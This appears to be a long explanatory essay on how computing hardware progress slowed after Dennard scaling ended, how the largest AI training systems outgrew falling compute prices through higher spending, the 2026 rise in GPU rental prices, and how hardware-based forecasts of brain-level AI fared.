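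Many supercomputer companies did not survive the change. Markoff (1998), in *A Maverick Builds a New Supercomputer in a PC World*, reported that Silicon Graphics had bought Cray Research in 1996 and that two other well-known makers had failed. One of them, Thinking Machines, failed even though it had specialised in computers with many processors, the design that won. The US defence research agency DARPA had backed many such companies under a programme that spent over $1 billion on computing between 1983 and 1993. Most of them went bankrupt or were sold. Larger companies, including IBM, hired their engineers and took over the market.

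Builders then began buying the network off the shelf as well. Supercomputers made entirely of standard processors and standard networks first appeared on the TOP500 in 1997 and made up over 60% of it by 2004. Their average speed on the list grew 111% a year over that period. For custom machines, which had been on the list since it began in 1993, the figure was 94%. Both rates are well above the 59% for a single microprocessor, because builders were also adding processors and improving the connections between them.

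Colwell's objection about memory also held for some kinds of work. The National Research Council estimated in 2005 that clusters of standard parts were about ten times as cost-effective as custom machines, but only for programs that needed little communication between processors. A standard Intel chip of the time could fetch 0.11 numbers from memory for each arithmetic operation, compared with 0.33 for a Cray X1 and 0.5 for an NEC SX-6. Programs that read from scattered memory locations left the Intel chip idle most of the time. *Benchmarks of Vector and RISC/cache-based parallel supercomputers*, from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, reports that a Cray machine with microprocessors ran a common signal-processing calculation at one-thirteenth of its theoretical speed.

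Some governments still paid extra for custom processors. Japan's Earth Simulator, a vector machine that cost about $500 million, led the TOP500 from 2002 until 2004.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Microprocessors had improved so quickly partly because their transistors kept shrinking. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years. More transistors would normally need more power and produce more heat, but for about three decades they did not, because of a relationship that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974, now called Dennard scaling.

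A transistor is a switch that uses energy each time it switches. The power it uses is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage) times the square of the voltage times the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of 1.4, which is about the change from one generation of chips to the next. Twice as many transistors now fit in the same area, and each can switch 1.4 times as fast. The heat then depends on whether the voltage falls too.

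| Change in one generation | Voltage falls by the same factor | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance of each transistor | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Voltage squared | ÷ 2 | no change |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | ÷ 2 | no change |
| Power per unit of area | no change | × 2 |

As long as the voltage fell, each generation of chips had twice the transistors and a faster clock for the same heat. Leakage ended this trend. A transistor turns on when the voltage reaches a threshold, and to run it quickly at a lower voltage, engineers must lower the threshold too. But a transistor lets a little current through even when it is off, and this leakage rises about tenfold each time the threshold drops by 60 to 100 millivolts. Leakage was negligible in older chips, but by the early 2000s it accounted for a large share of the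 power used by the fastest ones. Engineers could not keep lowering the threshold, so voltages levelled off at around one volt.

From then on, chips followed the right-hand column. Raising the clock speed every generation would have doubled the heat per unit of area each time, which would soon have exceeded what any affordable cooling system could remove. Even at a constant clock speed, heat per unit of area would rise by a factor of 1.4 each generation if all the transistors were in use.

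In May 2004, Intel cancelled Tejas and Jayhawk, its next single-core chips for desktop computers and servers, and turned to chips with two processors, or cores. In October it dropped a planned 4 GHz version of its Pentium 4. The clock speed of Intel's fastest desktop chip rose from 100 MHz in 1994 to 3.8 GHz in 2004, but only to about 6 GHz by 2024.

John Hennessy and David Patterson track the speed of single processors in their textbook *Computer Architecture*. These are the rates in its sixth edition:

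| Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 25% | 3.1 years |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 6.1 years |
| 2015–2018 | 3.5% | 20 years |

Heat was only one cause of the stall. The National Research Council describes processor speed as the product of three factors: how fast the circuits are, how finely the processor divides each instruction into steps, and how many instructions it carries out at once. By 2005 engineers had little more to gain from the last two. Scott (2007), of the supercomputer maker Cray, gave the same explanation and concluded that designers would have to hold clock speeds down and seek performance from parallel work.

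### Cheaper computing for work that can be divided

Transistors kept shrinking after 2004, and manufacturers used the extra room to put more cores on each chip. The National Research Council expected the combined speed of the cores to grow at least as fast as the speed of single processors had before. This was roughly correct for about ten years. Coyle and Hampton found that scores for running many tasks at once kept rising at about the same pace until around 2015, while scores for running a single task slowed soon after 2005.

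Their price data show how much each kind of user gained. The table gives the annual growth in performance per dollar.

| Type of work | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, one task, whole numbers | 29% | 15% | 6% |
| CPU, one task, decimal numbers | 43% | 21% | −13% |
| CPU, many tasks, whole numbers | 80% | 29% | 12% |
| CPU, many tasks, decimal numbers | 82% | 27% | 10% |
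| GPU, 32-bit decimal numbers (from 2006) | | 39% | 21% |

Single tasks continued to get cheaper for a decade after clock speeds stalled, though more slowly than work that could be spread over several cores. The gap grew much wider after 2015. For single tasks, the 6% growth in whole-number performance per dollar is too small to distinguish from zero in the data, and decimal arithmetic became more expensive. When many tasks could run together, performance per dollar still grew by 10% or more a year, and twice as fast on GPUs.

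GPUs take the multicore approach much further. They were built to draw images, which requires thousands of small calculations that can run at the same time, so their designers gave up speed on each calculation to fit in more arithmetic units. Training a neural network mostly involves multiplying large matrices, and that work can be split up just as well. Researchers began to use GPUs widely for machine learning around 2010, and AlexNet, an influential image-recognition system, ran on two of them in 2012. Clock speeds had been flat for eight years by then, but this hardly affected AI developers because their work suited GPUs, which were still improving quickly.

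### Which firms lost out

Most companies use software that somebody else wrote, and much of it could not use several cores. In *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law*, Neil Thompson (2017) estimated how this affected their productivity growth. The move to multicore chips came as a surprise, so firms had not chosen their software with it in mind, and only some had programs that could spread work over several cores. Thompson measured how poorly each firm's software matched the new chips and compared the productivity growth of well-matched and poorly matched firms around the time of the change.

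A firm whose mismatch was one standard deviation greater lost 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points of total factor productivity growth a year. (Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain.) Over ten years, a loss of 0.6 points a year adds up to about 6%. The surprise makes it less likely that badly run firms had simply picked the wrong software, but it does not rule out other differences between firms that used different programs. The study compares firms with each other, so it does not give the total loss to the economy.

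For the economy as a whole, Coyle and Hampton argued that slower progress in hardware is unlikely to explain the weak productivity growth that began in many countries in the mid-2000s, because computing continued to get much cheaper until about 2015. They put more weight on skills and organisation. Both their findings and Thompson's can be true, because an average over all types of computing includes gains that Thompson's poorly matched firms could not use.

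### The slowdown of the TOP500

The largest supercomputers already had thousands of processors in 2004, and stalled clock speeds did not slow their progress at first. Roadrunner, the first machine to reach a petaFLOP/s, arrived in 2008 and cost $140 million in 2023 dollars, by The Next Platform's figures. It was about a thousand times as fast as ASCI Red and cost twice as much.

The speed of the top supercomputer grew more slowly after about 2013. The first leader of the TOP500, in June 1993, reached 59.7 billion FLOP/s. In June 2013 China's Tianhe-2 took first place with 33.9 petaFLOP/s, so growth averaged 94% a year over those 20 years. From Tianhe-2 to LineShine, which took the lead in June 2026 at 2.198 exaFLOP/s, growth averaged 38% a year. Tianhe-2 was unusually fast for its time, which lowers the later rate, but starting from its predecessor, Titan, still gives only 43%.

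In 2007 Scott extended the old trend, half in jest, to an exaFLOP/s in 2019 and a thousand times that speed in 2030. He noted that this would not come at constant cost, size or power. The first exaFLOP/s came in 2022, three years later than his projection. If speed grows 38% a year from LineShine's level, it would reach a thousand exaFLOP/s around 2045.

Scott's caveat probably explains much of the delay. Once new chips stopped delivering large gains in speed for the same power, builders needed more chips, more electricity and more money for each increase in speed. The Next Platform puts the inflation-adjusted price of a leading machine at $72 million in 1997 and between $140 million and $215 million in 2008, and expects the next generation to cost far more.

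Competition from AI for hardware is a newer pressure. Only 27 of the 500 systems on the November 2026 TOP500 list were new, the fewest in its history, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the low turnover to AI data centres buying up new hardware, but that cannot explain a slowdown that started a decade before the AI boom. The list also leaves out many large commercial systems, whose owners have no need to submit them, so it is a poor guide to how fast the biggest AI clusters are growing.

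Even at the slower rate, the fastest supercomputers have improved far more than the processors inside them. The Cray-1 had a single processor with a theoretical speed of 160 million FLOP/s. LineShine has 13,789,440 cores and achieved about 159 billion FLOP/s per core on the ranking test. Over 50 years, speed per core grew about a thousandfold, while the number of cores grew almost 14-million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the extra cores account for 70% of the growth in total speed.

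The slow improvement of single processors thus greatly held back users whose work could not be divided among many processors, but had little effect on others. By Amdahl's law, if a thousandth of a job must run in sequence, all of LineShine's cores together can finish it at most a thousand times as fast as one core.

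## When did the largest AI systems grow faster than computing got cheaper?

From 2012 to 2026, the largest AI systems grew much faster than computing got cheaper, although the largest training runs grew little between 2018 and 2021. Most of the growth came from developers paying for more chips instead of waiting for prices to fall. In 2026, one measure of price-performance worsened because chip rents rose, while the leading developers kept expanding.

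### "AI and Compute"

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. It grew more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. Doubling every two years, as under Moore's law, would have given only a sevenfold increase. OpenAI concluded that, as long as the trend continued, it was worth preparing for systems far more capable than those of 2018.

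AI Impacts published two replies by guest authors. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) asked how long anyone could afford the trend. The compute used in the largest experiments was growing tenfold in just under a year. The computing that a dollar bought had grown tenfold every 4 years over the long run and every 12 years more recently, so the cost of the largest experiment must have been rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. On a logarithmic scale, these figures imply that cheaper computing explained only 8% to 24% of the growth and higher spending explained the rest.

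Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. He then worked out when the trend would reach the most that a company or the US government could plausibly spend on one experiment. For companies he used $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. For the US government he used $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, about the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak.

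| Who pays | Spending limit | Years until the trend reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology company | $20 billion | 3.7–4.6 |
| US government | $200 billion | 4.9–6.0 |
| US government, if new chips make computing 1,000 times cheaper than expected | $200 billion | 8.2–10.2 |

Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a US House committee that he expected the trend to continue for five years using proven hardware. Carey called this a bold prediction because, by his figures, companies would no longer be able to sustain the trend by then, and the government could sustain it for only about another year.

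In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Ben Garfinkel accepted, citing Carey, that the trend would meet financial and physical limits. He added his own argument that if AI's known progress since 2012 had taken far more computing than people realised, each increase in computing had achieved less than they thought. He compared this with drug research, where observers treat fast-growing budgets and steady output as a bad sign. Unless something major changed, he expected AI progress to slow fairly soon and to be disappointing when it did. He also pointed out that OpenAI's figures covered only the best-funded projects, so they were a poor guide to progress if it depended on the computing available to a typical talented researcher.

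The compute used in the largest training runs stopped doubling every 3.4 months almost as soon as OpenAI published that rate. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* compared OpenAI's chart with estimates for later models and found that the largest runs had less than doubled between 2018 and 2021. At OpenAI's rate, they would have doubled more than ten times. Part of the apparent stall may be due to the starting point, AlphaGo Zero, which was an exceptionally large project. Over a longer period, Epoch AI estimates that compute grew by a factor of four to five a year, or doubled every five to six months.

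Carey was therefore right that such fast growth could not last, but developers had not run out of money. By mid-2021 the trend would have required a single experiment costing between $1.4 billion and $4.5 billion, well below his $20 billion limit for a company. He had said his dates were upper bounds and that growth might stop sooner if AI research proved less useful than expected. Slower growth could continue much longer within his limits. Later researchers estimated that the total cost of training leading models rose 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, costs would take almost nine years to go from $10 million to $20 billion.

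Garfinkel's expectation of disappointing progress was less accurate. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning revenue at a rate of $105 billion a year, according to Epoch AI (2026).

### Five hundred AI supercomputers

The most detailed record of the machines used for training runs is *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). It draws on company announcements, the TOP500 list and databases of AI models to identify about 500 large computers with AI chips, each on a single campus, that started operating between 2019 and early 2025. Each had at least 1% of the speed of the leading AI supercomputer at the time. The paper fits trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they first ran.

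The researchers multiplied the number of chips by each chip's theoretical speed. They used reported costs where they could find them. Otherwise, they estimated costs from chip prices, adding an allowance for ordinary processors and networks but not for buildings or power generation. All costs are in 2025 dollars.

| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | Growth factor a year | 90% confidence interval |
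|---|---|---|
| Speed (16-bit) | 2.5 | 2.4–2.7 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 | 1.5–1.8 |
| Speed per chip | 1.6 | 1.5–1.7 |
| Hardware cost | 1.9 | 1.8–2.1 |
| Power needed | 2.0 | 1.6–2.2 |
| Speed per watt | 1.34 | 1.25–1.43 |

Dividing the growth in speed by the growth in cost gives 2.5 / 1.9, or about 1.32, so each dollar bought 32% more speed every year. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for ln 1.9 / ln 2.5, or 70%, of the growth in speed, and cheaper computing accounts for the other 30%. Taking the extremes of both confidence intervals gives a range of roughly 60% to 85% for spending's share.

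Part of that spending went to more expensive chips. Cost per chip rose about 19% a year (1.9 / 1.6), which corresponds to more than a third of the growth in speed per chip.

The leading system in March 2025 was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built with 200,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Pilz and colleagues estimate that its hardware cost $7 billion and that it needed 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 US households use. The leader in 2019, the US government's Summit, had 27,648 V100 chips, cost about $200 million and needed 13 megawatts.

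Colossus's theoretical speed is 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s, about 57 times Summit's 3.5 × 10^18. (A footnote in the paper gives 3.5 × 10^19 for Summit, which must be an error, because the main text makes Colossus over 50 times as fast.) Colossus cost 35 times as much as Summit, so speed per dollar grew by a factor of only 1.6 in six years, or less than 10% a year. Summit's low price probably explains the difference from the 32% trend, since public projects often get larger discounts. If a company would have paid three times as much for Summit, the gain in speed per dollar would be about 30% a year.

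The different growth rates of company and public systems support the view that budgets drove most of the growth. The speed of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, while that of the leading government and university systems grew 1.9-fold. Public buyers could buy the same kinds of chips, but their budgets rose more slowly. Companies owned less than 40% of the total computing speed in the dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. By 2025 the largest public machine, El Capitan, was 22% as fast as Colossus.

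Training compute grew through longer runs as well as faster machines. The speed of the largest company-owned machines grew about 3.0-fold a year, counting each chip's best speed in any number format common in AI training, and the length of the longest runs grew 1.4-fold a year. Multiplied together, these rates give 4.2-fold, which matches the growth in compute used by the largest runs. In every year studied, the largest company-owned machine was about ten times as fast as the largest training run required. Some of the remaining capacity went to preliminary experiments, which the comparison leaves out. Developers could therefore have trained somewhat larger models on existing machines.

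The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and only about half the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and Google says little about where it uses its own chips. If the missing share stayed about the same from year to year, the growth rates would still be roughly right. However, the few records from 2017 and 2018 include several machines far above the later trend, so starting earlier would probably lower the estimated growth. The 70% share for spending depends on the cost estimates, which are the least certain, with 90% of them expected to be within a factor of three of the true figure.

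### Buying more chips at the same price

Price-performance hardly improved from early 2023 to mid-2024, when most buyers were choosing the H100. Quarterly sales data from Epoch AI allow a comparison with buyers' spending. The last row of the table converts each quarter's purchases into the number of H100s with the same total performance.

| | Early 2023 | Mid-2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips in the quarter | $3.8 billion | $26.9 billion | $60.1 billion |
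| Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | 0.92 | 0.98 | 2.32 |
| Performance bought, in H100s | 130,000 | 1.0 million | 5.4 million |

In the first 15 months, the performance buyers bought each quarter rose 7.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 97% of that growth. Over the next 18 months, it rose another 5.3-fold, but spending accounts for only 48% of that growth because buyers were moving to Nvidia's much better Blackwell chips.

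These figures cover sales across the whole market, and a chip may go unused for months after it is sold. But the largest machines followed the same pattern. Colossus uses chips from the H100 generation, whose price-performance had barely changed, so xAI could reach that size only by spending more. A forecaster who relied on price-performance in mid-2024 would have seen almost no progress while computing capacity was growing rapidly.

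### The rise in rents in 2026

Chip rental prices reflect shortages sooner than average purchase prices do. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026.

The rent for the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose faster than the rent for the older H200. According to the investor Tunguz, Ornn, which publishes an index of chip rents, recorded an increase for the B200 from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. The gap between the two chips' hourly rents widened from $0.28 to $1.80 over the same period, so the H200's rent rose from about $2.03 to $3.15, or 55%.

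The rental price of a B200 reached $6.11 on 30 May and then fell. In June, TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026) reported that traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted the price would return to that peak, but it had by September. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, gives a price of $8.92 in early December.

Cloud companies raised their advertised prices too. Nebius, for example, announced GPU rental increases of up to 21% for 1 October (钛媒体, *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*).

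| Chip and type of rent | Before | After | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% | SemiAnalysis |
| B200, Ornn index | $2.31 (early March) | $4.95 (six weeks later) | +114% | Tunguz |
| B200, Ornn index | $6.38 (early September) | $8.92 (early December) | +40% | Сизов |
| B200, SemiAnalysis index | $5.52 (early September) | $6.62 (early December) | +20% | Сизов |
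| H100, Nebius advertised rate | $3.85 | $4.50 (from October) | +17% | 钛媒体 |
| H200, Nebius advertised rate | $4.50 | $5.40 (from October) | +20% | 钛媒体 |
| B200, Nebius advertised rate | $7.15 | $8.50 (from October) | +19% | 钛媒体 |

The two B200 indexes differ by a factor of two on the autumn increase, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but every measure in the table went up. The chips did not change, so a dollar of rental bought fewer operations. It bought 28% fewer on an H100 with a one-year contract, and about 74% fewer on a B200 between March and December, according to Ornn's index.

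SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage to a sudden increase in demand. In a single quarter, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion. Use of freely downloadable models also rose sharply, and developers had raised money to spend on chips. By spring, cloud companies had no on-demand capacity left to rent.

Supply could not catch up quickly because the surge in demand had also made almost everything else the chips depend on scarce. SemiAnalysis lists memory chips, fibre-optic cable, space in data centres and the gas turbines that power them. Nebius's prices are consistent with this. Its charge for memory on ordinary servers rose by about 41%, twice as much as any of its GPU rates.

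Tunguz notes that jumps in the B200's rental price coincided with releases of major AI models. New models may well have increased demand, but developers release them so often that many price jumps would fall near a release by chance.

*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that chip rents rose during 2026 while customers paid less per token, the fragment of text by which developers charge for their models. Developers can charge less per token while paying more per chip if each chip produces more tokens. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes such efficiency gains and adds that usage grew even faster, so total spending kept rising.

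### What the leading developers spent

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year.

Because rents rose, these figures overstate the growth in computing during 2026. If a developer spent four times as much on the same chips at rents 38% higher, it would get 2.9 times as much computing. But long contracts protect developers from some of the increase, and newer chips do more work per hour.

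AI developers spend only part of their money on training. According to estimates used by Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. Much of the computing that developers buy serves customers, so total spending can grow fourfold in a year while the largest training run grows more slowly.

### Why rents can rise while new chips are better value

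At the end of 2025, Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.3 times as much performance per purchase dollar as an H100. The H100 sold for $26,000 that year. If anyone could buy GB300s and start using them immediately, nobody would pay more than about $11,000 for an H100, and its rent would fall too. But the H100's rent rose because buyers could not get enough of the new chips into service.

Rent is the price of an hour on a chip that is already running. The number of such chips is almost fixed from month to month, so when demand jumps, rents rise until some customers decide not to rent. The purchase price is what a manufacturer charges for a chip that may arrive months later and then can't run until memory, a building and electricity are available. Better chips therefore lower rents only once enough of them are running.

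In the meantime, owners of working chips make large profits. An H100 bought for $26,000 pays for itself in 21 months if rented out at $1.70 an hour, and in 15 months at $2.35, before electricity and other running costs. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, gives a payback time of about nine months for cloud companies renting out B200s. Payback times would not have become so short if Nvidia had raised its prices as fast as rents rose.

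Older chips also keep their value because many jobs do not need the newest ones. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that freely downloadable models extend the useful life of older chips because users can run the models on them. Ornn sells data about chip rents, so it has an interest in that market, but its argument fits the rise in H100 and H200 rents.

### What keeps the largest systems growing

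The largest AI systems can grow faster than computing gets cheaper only while someone funds the extra spending. Much of that money now comes from customers. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August 2026. Revenue on that scale lets a developer keep renting computing even when the hourly price rises.

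Borrowing lets companies start building before they have the revenue to pay for it. When Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it planned to invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure, its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project. Lenders agreed to much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped that year.

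Lenders have become more cautious about some borrowers. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*, write that CoreWeave, which rents Nvidia chips to AI developers, pays 7% interest on most of its debt, but buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15% to 16%. A company that pays the higher rate has to charge more for the same chip, so interest rates can raise rents even when hardware prices stay the same. According to 中财网, Nvidia has supported its cloud customers with guarantees of up to $118 billion, which help maintain its own sales.

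Developers need available chips and electricity as well as money. The four-to-fivefold annual growth in training compute is hard to sustain if every developer expands at once, but the leaders can grow faster than the total supply of computing by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and less than that a year earlier. High rental prices for computing make this shift easier because they push out customers who cannot pay as much.

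The total is still growing quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will spend $770 billion on capital investment in 2026. Part of such spending goes on leases and power contracts for future data centres, so it takes time to relieve a shortage. Electricity may take the longest to secure. The power needs of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every 13 months from 2019 to 2025, and a developer with enough money and chips still needs a power connection to run them.

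By late November 2026 some reports suggested that the shortage was easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that Anthropic had handed back some chips and that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rents from $15.50 to about $11. New US restrictions on Chinese customers' remote use of Nvidia chips had also freed some capacity. The chief executive of one cloud company estimated that this might return a gigawatt to the market, more than three times what Colossus needed, but did not expect a glut.

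The rental indexes had not begun a sustained fall by early December. Ornn's head of markets told TechCrunch that on-demand rents had dipped once, when the restrictions took effect, and the head of research at Silicon Data, another index provider, saw no sign of weaker demand. Servers can go unsold while rents stay high if manufacturers deliver chips faster than data centres can install them.

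## How did published AI forecasts based on hardware turn out?

The best-known forecasts were fairly accurate about supercomputers and less consistent about the price of computing. Their larger mistakes were about how much computing AI would need, who would pay for it and how quickly algorithms would improve.

Most hardware-based AI forecasts started with an estimate of how many operations per second the human brain performs, then extended a hardware trend until a computer could match it. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in a 1988 book and updated the calculation with ten more years of data in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar forecast in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), and the inventor Ray Kurzweil did so in books published in 1999 and 2005. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for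 brain emulation, which means simulating a brain on a computer in enough detail to reproduce what it does.

| Forecast | Hardware | Assumed growth | Target (operations per second) | Predicted date | When it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | $10,000 computer | Past trend continues | 10^13 | 2020–2030 | About 2008, on graphics chips |
| Moravec, 1998 | Top supercomputer | Doubling every 12–18 months | 10^14 | By 2008 | 2005 |
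| Moravec, 1998 | $1,000 computer | Doubling every 12–18 months | 10^14 | Before 2030 | About 2023, on graphics chips |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Top supercomputer | Doubling every 12–18 months | 10^14 | 2004–2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Top supercomputer | Doubling every 12–18 months | 10^17 | 2015–2024 | 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | $1,000 computer | Doubling time keeps shrinking | 2 × 10^16 | About 2020 | Not yet; 250 times short in 2023 |
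| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Top supercomputer | Tenfold every 3.7 years | 10^18 | 2019 | 2022 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | $1 million of ordinary computers | Tenfold every 6.4 years | 10^15 | 2023 | About 2008, on graphics chips |

Moravec measured speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). MIPS and FLOP per second have risen together closely enough that either works for forecasts this rough, although an instruction is not the same as a FLOP.

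### How much computing does a brain do?

Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, because engineers had written programs that did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 10^14 instructions per second.

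Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain rose a hundredfold between 1974 and 1998. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that he got 10^12 operations per second in 1974 by counting the brain's switching operations. In his 1988 book he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13, and in 1998 he scaled by volume instead and got 10^14.

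Other methods gave higher estimates. Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and got about 10^17 operations per second. He treated this as an upper limit and Moravec's figure as a lower limit. Kurzweil assumed fewer connections and got 2 × 10^16. In a reply to Moravec's paper, Sandberg counted the links between small columns of brain cells and got 10^16. Ten years later, his roadmap with Bostrom listed levels of detail that needed from 10^15 to 10^43 operations per second.

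All of these are estimates of the speed needed to run a finished mind, not of the computing needed to create one. Passing Moravec's 10^14 in 2005 did not bring a supercomputer any closer to human intelligence. Bostrom knew that software was a separate problem, and guessed that neuroscientists would understand the brain's learning methods well enough by about 2012. In a 2005 postscript, he noted that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

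The roadmap identified computing power and money for large scanning facilities as the factors most likely to hold back brain emulation. In 2022, computers reached the speed the roadmap gave for simulating a human brain at the level of individual neurons, but nobody had a map of a human brain to simulate. *Building Brains on a Computer*, by Schons, cites a 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, which estimated that mapping even a mouse's brain would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and another $7 billion to $21 billion for people to check the results.

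### Did the hardware trends hold?

For about 20 years, supercomputer performance grew within the range Bostrom forecast. He started from a machine that performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second in December 1997. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 by October 2005, and Summit passed 10^17 on the TOP500 test in June 2018. Performance doubled every 15 months over that period, in the middle of Bostrom's range. The slowdown after 2013 shows up in the later forecast by Sandberg and Bostrom, which predicted 10^18 operations per second three years too early.

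One of Bostrom's dates was probably right because two errors cancelled. His later essay, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, assumed a slower doubling time of two years but still predicted that supercomputers would reach 10^17 before 2019. That fits a starting point of 10^15 in 2005, as IBM originally planned for Blue Gene. The actual machine was about a quarter as fast, but supercomputer speeds then doubled more often than every two years.

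Forecasts of cheap computing are harder to score because the answer depends on what counts as a computer. Moravec's 1988 target works out at $1 per billion operations per second. In 2008 some people estimated that consumer graphics chips already cost about $0.20 per billion, while Microwulf, a small, low-cost cluster of ordinary processors, cost $48 per billion. Moravec had extrapolated from general-purpose machines and did not anticipate the use of graphics chips. Whether his 1998 target had been met by 2023 depends on the arithmetic used. That year, $1,000 bought about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s of graphics chips in 32-bit arithmetic, slightly too little, or about 4 × 10^14 in 8-bit arithmetic, more than enough. Neither figure includes the rest of the computer.

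Kurzweil's forecast missed by much more than Moravec's, although both used the same measure. It required $1,000 to buy 200 times as much computing as Moravec's did, and about ten years earlier. Even in 8-bit arithmetic, the graphics chips of 2023 provided only about a fiftieth of his target. If 32-bit performance per dollar keeps growing 33% a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2006 to 2021, it will reach his target in about 2043.

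### The case for the long curve

Kurzweil based his forecast on a plot of calculations per second per $1,000 that went back to 1900 and bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* defended that curve in 2023, arguing that studies finding a doubling time of two to three years are misleading because they cover only one type of hardware. Each type starts slowly, accelerates and levels off, and then another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. A forecaster who studied only the current type would therefore miss the next jump.

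The post added AMD's RX 7600 graphics chip to the plot. The chip delivered 21.4 trillion FLOP/s for $270, which the author considered on trend. By the author's fit, price-performance was then doubling every 0.93 years, and the doubling time was still shrinking. That fit implied roughly a thousandfold improvement by 2030, compared with about tenfold on an ordinary exponential trend.

A thousandfold gain in seven years requires a doubling every 0.7 years. Growth so far has been much slower. In Epoch AI's series for the average purchase, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2025. Even a constant doubling time of 0.93 years would have raised it about eightfold over that period.

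Growth in performance per dollar has also slowed. A former chip designer who commented on the post looked up how long each hundredfold gain had taken. The one that began in 1997 took 6 years, the next took 9, and the one that ended with the RX 7600 took 11. The average doubling time therefore lengthened from 0.9 years to about 1.7.

Growth in computing power per dollar accelerated earlier in the century, but unevenly. According to AI Impacts, the economist William Nordhaus found that computing power per dollar grew less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80% a year after 1980. A forecaster in 1979 who looked back over 20 years would have seen no sign of acceleration. AI Impacts also notes that several well-known datasets draw on Moravec's, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

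The best remaining argument for the curve is that prices could fall even if the chips don't improve. Another commenter noted reports that 80% to 90% of an H100's price was profit, so real competition might make it several times cheaper, though that could happen only once. AMD, which made the chip at the end of the author's plot, earned just $0.4 billion in operating income on $23 billion of revenue in 2023, so it had little room to cut its prices. A new type of hardware could still restore the trend, but we can't predict from the curve what it would be or when it would arrive.

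### How many years does the choice of metric add?

Sandberg and Bostrom dated each level of brain simulation twice. One date assumed ordinary computers and the other assumed supercomputers, which were improving faster.

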